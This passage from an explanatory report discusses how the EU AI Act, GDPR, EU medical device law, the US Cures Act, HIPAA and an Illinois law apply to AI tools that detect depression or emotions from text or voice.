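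Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition counts as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) again limit the category to systems that use biometric data, so a detector that reads only typed text doesn't fall under the Act's emotion-recognition provisions. One that also uses pauses or tone of voice probably does, since the guidelines on prohibited practices list detecting depression among the uses of emotion recognition. Transcribed speech is less clear-cut because the detector uses only words, but other software must process the voice to produce them.

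Under this distinction, an employer who analysed workers' voices for signs of depression would break the ban unless the system was a certified medical device, and that exception doesn't cover monitoring general wellbeing. Analysing the same workers' emails would not break the ban or trigger the Act's duty to tell people that they are subject to emotion recognition.

Other rules could still apply. The AI Act separately treats some systems for managing workers and pricing health insurance as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to health data. The EU's highest court has held that such protection can extend to sensitive facts inferred from other data. Covert screening for depression would therefore be hard to justify in the EU, even if it used only text.

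A detector sold for diagnosis can also be high-risk as a medical device. According to a companion part of the European Commission's draft, a product is high-risk if it needs assessment by an outside body and is either covered by one of the listed product laws or a safety component of such a product. Software that informs diagnosis usually needs that assessment under EU device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that lawmakers rejected a proposal to regulate medical AI through device law alone, so developers have to meet both sets of requirements.

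Recent amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). High-risk systems will have to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to trace a circuit.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software. A list of quoted symptoms would be easier to review than a circuit diagram or a probability alone. The exemption doesn't cover software that gives its results directly to patients.

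The US health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it generally doesn't stop a social media company from analysing its users' posts. State laws can be stricter. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. Unlike the EU's definition of emotion recognition, this restriction doesn't depend on biometric data, so it could apply to a detector that reads only text, even if its developers could explain how it works.
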